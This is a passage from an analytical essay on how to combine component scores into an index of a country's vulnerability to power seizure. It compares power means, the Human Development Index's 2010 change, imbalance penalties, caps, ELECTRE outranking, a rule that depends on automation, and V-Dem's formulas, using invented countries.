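The builder chooses p. At p = 1, the formula is the arithmetic mean. It is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts that average. For A, the reciprocals of 95, 90 and 10 add up to 0.1216, a third of that is 0.0405, and 1 ÷ 0.0405 is 24.7. As p becomes very negative, the result approaches the lowest score.

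For equal weights, the rate at which one component makes up for another also depends on p:

points of r needed for one lost point of j = (score on r ÷ score on j)^(1 − p)

The last column applies this to A, with institutions as r and dispersal as j.

| p | A | B | C | Points of institutions A needs per lost point of dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 55.7 | 65 | 47.2 | 3.1 |
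| 0 (geometric) | 44.1 | 65 | 44.7 | 9.5 |
| −1 | 24.7 | 65 | 40.7 | 90 |
| −5 | 12.5 | 65 | 34.6 | about 735,000 |
| Minimum | 10 | 65 | 30 | No amount is enough |

These rates hold only for tiny changes, but they show how quickly offsetting becomes impossible in practice. By p = −1, A would need to gain 90 points on institutions for each point it lost on dispersal, but it can gain only five.

Power means such as the geometric mean also change when points move between components. In the food, drink and sanitation example in *Step 6 Aggregation*, Caperna also moves one point from the low sanitation score to drink, which leaves the arithmetic mean unchanged but lowers the geometric mean by 31%. If A moved five points from dispersal to institutions, its arithmetic mean would stay at 65, but its geometric mean would drop from 44.1 to 35.6.

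The right p can't be calculated from the data, but a builder can estimate it by asking a panel of experts which country with equal scores on everything would be as safe as A. If they say a country with 30 on everything is about as safe, p must be about −0.65, which gives C a total of 41.9. The builder should then test this p on another made-up country. It implies that a country with 60, 60 and 30 is as safe as one with 46 on everything. If the panel finds that absurd, no single p matches its members' beliefs, and the index needs a different kind of rule.

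The geometric mean is a reasonable compromise for index builders with no firm view on which formula to use. In *A new class of composite indicators*, Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) analysed 2019 human development data and found that its rankings were the closest to those from power means with other values of p. This is not evidence that the geometric mean describes coups correctly.

The builder should choose the bottom of the scale as carefully as p. The dispersal scale runs from one body to six, so A's score of 10 stands for one and a half bodies. If the scale started at zero bodies, A's dispersal score would become 25 and C's 87.5. A's geometric mean would jump from 44.1 to 59.8, while C's would rise only from 44.7 to 45.1. Two nearly tied countries would end up almost 15 points apart without any change in who controls their drones. The arithmetic mean is less sensitive, but A's would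 still rise by five points. A score of 0 should therefore have a meaning that doesn't depend on the countries in the sample, such as "one person can act alone".

### The Human Development Index changes its mean

The best-known switch from one mean to another took place in 2010. The Human Development Index had averaged its scores for health, education and income since 1990. That year's report began to multiply them instead:

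old index = (health + education + income) ÷ 3

new index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and income enters as a logarithm, so an extra dollar raises the score less in a rich country. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) calls the new formula arguably the report's most significant innovation in measurement. The UN still uses it, according to the *Human Development Report 2023/2024 technical notes* (2024).

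*What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a defence of the change published by New York University's Development Research Institute, says the purpose was to limit offsetting.

In NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), the economist Martin Ravallion called perfect substitution a dubious feature of the old index, but regretted that the fix had taken 20 years and had brought new problems. One was that it sharply lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, even with the underlying data held constant.

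His more important criticism concerns how the index trades income against life expectancy. An index that combines the two puts an implicit price on a year of life, equal to the extra income that would offset its loss. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculates this price for each country. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest, it was $0.51, less than 0.3% of average income. In the richest countries it was about $9,000. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, though average incomes differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and cut life expectancy by a year would have raised the country's score. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

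Zimbabwe's income score was close to the bottom of its scale, so the geometric mean valued any gain in income far more highly than gains in anything else, including life expectancy. The formula was working as its designers intended, but nobody seems to have asked whether this trade-off was acceptable.

A power-seizure index could go wrong in the same way. A geometric mean is most sensitive to changes in the lowest component, which in Country C is institutions. If C gained 10 points of institutional constraint and lost 20 points of dispersal, its total would rise slightly, from 44.7 to 45, even though C would have removed one of the five or so bodies that must agree before its drones can act. Someone who adopted the geometric mean to protect dispersal probably didn't intend this.

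The argument over the Human Development Index also shows why a builder should check an index's rankings as well as its exchange rates, since a formula can do well on one and badly on the other. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion proposed an alternative that keeps substitution imperfect but has less troubling trade-offs. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the alternative's trade-offs are more sensible, but argues that the official index produces more sensible rankings.

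### A penalty for imbalance

Another approach keeps the arithmetic mean and subtracts something for unevenness. The Mazziotta–Pareto index, in the form for scales on which higher is better, is

total = mean − variance ÷ mean

A's scores are 30 above, 25 above and 55 below their mean of 65. The average squared distance is about 1,517, and dividing it by 65 gives a penalty of 23.3, which lowers A's total to 41.7. B's scores are all equal, so its total stays at 65. C's penalty of 12.3 lowers its total to 37.7.

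This penalty puts A back above C, making the order B, A, C. Readers can also easily split A's total into its parts, 65 for average level minus 23.3 for imbalance. Mariani and colleagues show that the formula belongs to a wider family in which the index builder can apply a similar penalty to any power mean.

The penalty can lower a country's total when it disperses control, which is a flaw in an index meant to discourage concentrated control. If C dispersed control of its drones even further and raised that score from 85 to 100, its mean would rise from 50 to 55. But its scores would also be more uneven, so the penalty would grow to 18.5 and its total would fall from 37.7 to 36.5.

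Like the ordinary power means, the formula also doesn't account for which component is low. Country D, the earlier example with strong courts, a captured press and widely dispersed force (90, 10 and 90), gets 40.9, almost the same as A. A builder who thinks concentrated force is worse than a captured press has to add that to the rule separately.

The size of the penalty also depends on how the builder prepares the scores. Mazziotta and Pareto standardize regional Italian data so that each indicator has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. On that scale, Valle d'Aosta's scores range from 89.4 to 108.1, and the penalty is only about half a point. A builder who borrows the formula without checking the scale could get a penalty far harsher than in their examples, or one so mild that it has no effect.

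### Caps with and without a cliff

A cap limits a country's overall score when one chosen component is too low. In this version, a country with dispersal below 25 cannot score above 30, and every other country gets the arithmetic mean. Country A scores 30, B scores 65 and C scores 50.

Small changes in dispersal near the cut-off can affect the total too much. If A's dispersal score rose from 24 to 26, its total would rise from 30 to 70.3, and a modest measurement error could have the same effect. Below the cut-off, the government would also gain no points by improving dispersal, since dispersal scores of 3 and 24 both give a total of 30.

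A graded cap replaces the cliff with a slope:

total = the lower of the arithmetic mean and (10 + 2 × dispersal)

The table shows A with its courts and press unchanged and its dispersal rising.

| A's dispersal | Arithmetic mean | Hard cap | Graded cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 | 69.7 | 30 | 58 |
| 26 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 62 |
| 31 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 40 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

When A's dispersal rises from 24 to 26, its total now rises by 4 points instead of about 40. While the cap applies, each point of dispersal adds two points to A's total, and better courts add nothing. Once dispersal reaches 31, the cap no longer affects A, and institutions count in full again. B and C keep their totals of 65 and 50 because their dispersal is high enough that the cap doesn't lower them.

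The slope is also harder to explain than the hard cap at 25, which gives legislators a rule they can remember: a country where only one or two bodies need to agree cannot score above 30. Two bodies correspond to a dispersal score of 20 and three to 40, so no whole number of bodies gives a score near the cut-off. Scores such as 24 or 26 arise only when analysts adjust the count, for example because an approver rarely has time to object. An index that published unadjusted counts could therefore use the hard cap with less worry about the sudden change at the cut-off, though miscounting two bodies as three would still move A a long way.

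### Comparing countries in pairs

Munda and Nardo's *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009) develops the kind of pairwise voting that ranks A first when used on its own, though adding a veto can prevent this.

The French decision theorist Bernard Roy introduced such a rule in the late 1960s, in a method called ELECTRE I. In *Outranking Methods*, Bouyssou explains that one option counts as at least as good as another if it passes two tests. The components on which it does at least as well must together carry enough weight, and it must not trail on any other component by more than a set amount, called the veto threshold.

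Suppose the components have equal weight, a country needs two of the three votes, and the veto threshold for dispersal is 50 points.

- **A against B.** A wins on institutions and civic resilience, but trails by 55 on dispersal. The veto applies, so A doesn't outrank B. B has only one vote, so it doesn't outrank A either.
- **A against C.** A again has two votes, but trails by 75. Neither outranks the other.
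- **B against C.** B has two votes and trails by only 20 on dispersal, so B outranks C.

The veto keeps A from ranking first but doesn't rank it last, because A can't be compared with the other countries. That may be the fairest description of a country with superb courts and a single drone command, but it isn't a score, and a newspaper would have trouble reporting it. ELECTRE I was designed to select a small set of best options. If a government used it to shortlist model countries, the list would include both A and B, since neither outranks the other and B outranks C.

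A related method, ELECTRE TRI, sorts options into categories and suits a warning system better. The builder defines a borderline case, such as a country that scores 50 on everything, and rates a country "adequately protected" only if it outranks that case. With a dispersal veto at 30 points, B qualifies. A wins enough votes but is excluded because it trails the borderline case by 40 points on dispersal. C is excluded because it wins only one vote. The index can list the reason for each exclusion, so A's government would know to split its drone command and C's would know to fix its courts.

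Bouyssou suggests setting the veto by asking questions about imaginary options. A panel might compare a country that leads on institutions and civic resilience but has a dispersal score of 0 with a rival whose dispersal is 100. If the panel accepts that the first country is at least as safe, dispersal needs no veto. If not, the builder raises the first country's dispersal until the panel accepts it. If that happens at 51, the gap is 49, and a threshold of 50 fits. Bouyssou adds that the threshold may have to vary along the scale. It probably does here, because a 55-point drop from 100 still leaves more than three bodies that must agree, while the same drop from 65 leaves fewer than two.

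These methods are a poor fit for a small index. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010) say in *ELECTRE Methods* that the procedures work better with more than five criteria, and Caperna notes that pairwise methods do badly with few countries. Bouyssou also points out that one country can outrank a second, and the second a third, without the first outranking the third. An index with three components has little reason to accept these problems when a graded cap expresses nearly the same belief.

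### A rule that depends on automation

All the rules so far treat a country the same way whether its army consists of soldiers or robots. Yet the main reason for limiting what A's courts can offset is that courts restrain force through people. The following rule is only an illustration of how a formula could take that into account. Let h be the share of a country's force that needs human cooperation to act, from 0 to 1. Then

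restraint = h × institutional constraint + (1 − h) × dispersal

With h at 0.9, A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 10, or 86.5. With h at 0.2, it scores 27.

| Share of force that needs people (h) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86.5 | 65 | 35.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 65 | 57.5 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 65 | 74 |
| 0 | 10 | 65 | 85 |

A is the safest of the three as long as people are needed for at least about 65% of its force. It falls below C when that share reaches about 54%, even though its judges and drone command stay the same. Under this rule, strong institutions can therefore offset concentrated control in today's armies, as defenders of offsetting argue, but not in a fully automated one, as their critics argue. The rule also works for countries with no automated force, because h is then 1 and dispersal doesn't affect the score.

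An average share can badly mislead, however, because a usurper needs only enough units to seize the state. In the earlier army of ten units, three of them automated under one officer, the average h is 0.7, which gives A a score of 69.5. But if three units are enough to seize the state while the rest stand aside, the officer can do it without anyone else's cooperation. The right h is then 0, and A scores 10. If loyal units would resist and the officer needed five units, two of the five would be human, so h would be 0.4 and A would score 44. The builder should therefore measure h within the decisive share of force that would be easiest to seize, which requires judging who would fight back.

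The formula leaves out civic resilience. Adding it back as a third of the total would raise A from 27 to 48 when h is 0.2, so the press would offset what the courts no longer could. That may be right for measuring how long a usurper can hold power, but it would hide the danger of a quick seizure.

C's 74 at the same level of automation is also too kind, because C's courts are weak and an elected leader could dismantle them without using any drones. The rule describes only the route that relies on force. A builder could score the legal route separately, for instance as the average of institutions and civic resilience, and give each country the lower of its two results, since a usurper can choose the easier route. With h at 0.2:

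| Country | Seizure by force | Dismantling checks by law | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 92.5 | 27 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 74 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

This version allows offsetting within each route to the extent that it works there, but doesn't let safety on one route make up for exposure on another.

Automation could also determine the exponent p in a power mean. Mariani and colleagues describe a method that gives a lower p to countries with a lower average score. An index of power seizure might instead let p fall with h, for example p = 2h − 1. A's total would then be 65 with an all-human force, 44.1 with a half-automated one and 24.7 with full automation. The linear relationships in both formulas are guesses. If institutions lose their hold suddenly, once the last reluctant crew is gone, a formula that declines gradually will give false comfort until then.

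### How V-Dem mixes sums and products

Builders who can't decide whether to add or multiply can do both, as the V-Dem Institute does in its Electoral Democracy Index. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, give the formula. Each of five components runs from 0 to 1, and

index = ½ × product of the five + ½ × weighted average of the five

In the weighted average, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression count for a quarter each, and elected officials and suffrage for an eighth each.

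The argument for multiplying is that some failures make other strengths worthless. If officials rig the vote count, it hardly matters that every adult has the right to vote. The argument for adding is that strengths sometimes help even when something else is missing. Swiss women had no national vote before 1971, but they could strike, protest and read an independent press, which made Switzerland more democratic than Mussolini's Italy. Coppedge and colleagues find both arguments valid and see no strong reason to prefer either, so they give the two equal weight.

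Applied to three equally weighted components, the formula gives A 36.8, B 46.2 and C 29.5. B loses almost 19 points despite being perfectly balanced, because the product of three fractions is smaller than any of them. These totals therefore can't be read on the same scale as the others. A stays ahead of C because their products are nearly equal and A's average is much higher.

V-Dem's more demanding indices, such as the one for liberal democracy, use a formula that comes closer to the conditional rule. With P for electoral democracy and L for the liberal component,

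index = 0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × P^1.585 × L

The last term makes each component add more to the score when the other is high. The exponent reflects a judgement that a country with a perfect L and a P of 0.5, roughly where countries begin to count as electoral democracies, should score exactly 0.5. Coppedge and colleagues describe the formula as tentative and as the outcome of long deliberation among V-Dem's researchers.

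Substituting dispersal for P and institutional constraint for L in the formula gives 25.6 for A, 45.3 for B and 38.4 for C. One more point of institutional constraint adds only 0.26 points to A's total, compared with 0.64 to C's. Critics of offsetting expect this pattern, in which courts matter less as control becomes concentrated. But the formula always gives institutions some value, since a country with a dispersal score of 0 and perfect institutions would still score 25 points.

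The choice of formula makes little difference to V-Dem's results. Its official index correlates at between 0.94 and 0.99 with five alternatives, including a pure sum and a pure product, because countries that do well on one component of democracy tend to do well on the others. But the correlations would be high even if the formulas disagreed completely about a few countries that are strong on some components and weak on others. Those countries are the reason a power-seizure index needs a special rule, so the high correlations don't show that the choice of formula is unimportant for such an index.

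### Choosing a rule and showing the others

Each rule in the table rests on an assumption about how seizures of power work. All the totals are safety scores, and those in the last row are 100 minus the geometric danger totals.

| Rule | Belief about seizure that it encodes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Better courts make up for concentrated force at the same rate everywhere | 65 | 65 | 50 |
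| Geometric mean | Any weakness matters more the deeper it is, whichever component it affects | 44.1 | 65 | 44.7 |
| Minimum | One failed protection of any kind is enough | 10 | 65 | 30 |
| Imbalance penalty | Uneven protection is dangerous in itself | 41.7 | 65 | 37.7 |
| Graded cap on dispersal | With too few people in control, other protections stop helping | 30 | 65 | 50 |
| Pairwise votes with a veto | A majority of strengths counts, unless a country trails too far on one | No rank | Above C | Below B |
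| Conditional rule, h = 0.2 | Institutions restrain force only through the people it needs | 27 | 65 | 74 |
| Geometric mean of danger scores | A seizure needs every protection to fail together | 83.5 | 65 | 59.1 |

B scores 65 under every rule that produces a number, so balanced countries can't be used to tell which rule is right. A's score ranges from 10 to 83.5 depending on the rule. A builder who picks a formula because it is familiar therefore largely decides A's score without discussing what it should be.

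A better procedure starts with the possible routes to usurping power. For each route, the index builder lists who the usurper would be, what that person would need, and which courts, officers or journalists could still stop them. An institution counts toward a route's score only if it is on that route's list.

The rule should follow from this list, and the builder should fix it before seeing any real country's total. Otherwise the builder will be tempted to adjust the cap until an ally escapes it or a rival doesn't. The defence of the new Human Development Index rightly argues that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. The builder can also test the conclusions without knowing who gains, by showing a panel the invented countries A, B, C and D and asking whether their order and the exchange rates look reasonable. If they don't, the builder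 can revise the rule before entering the real data.

The published index should include the scores that other aggregation rules would have given. The V-Dem dataset already does this, listing additive and multiplicative versions alongside the official index (V-Dem 2026). Mazziotta and Pareto suggest a compact alternative, an interval from a country's minimum to its arithmetic mean. The interval would be 10 to 65 for A, the single point 65 for B, and 30 to 50 for C. Its width shows how much a country's total depends on offsetting and does not reflect sampling error.

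Such intervals also show which comparisons don't depend on the averaging rule. In the Italian data, even Calabria's minimum of 81.7 is above Sicily's mean of 81.6, so Calabria does better however much offsetting one allows. B is safer than C, and at least as safe as A, under any power mean from the minimum to the arithmetic mean. C's interval lies inside A's, so the order of those two does depend on the rule, and the index should note this next to their ranks.

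The interval leaves out rules that treat dispersal specially. C's score of 74 under the conditional rule is far above the interval's upper end, so a builder who uses that rule should print its result separately, with the value of h used. The entry for A might then give 27 if a fifth of its decisive force depends on people, 86.5 if nine tenths does, and 65 by simple averaging. A legislator could see that the country's safety depends on how many soldiers it replaces, and could ask the defence ministry for the number.
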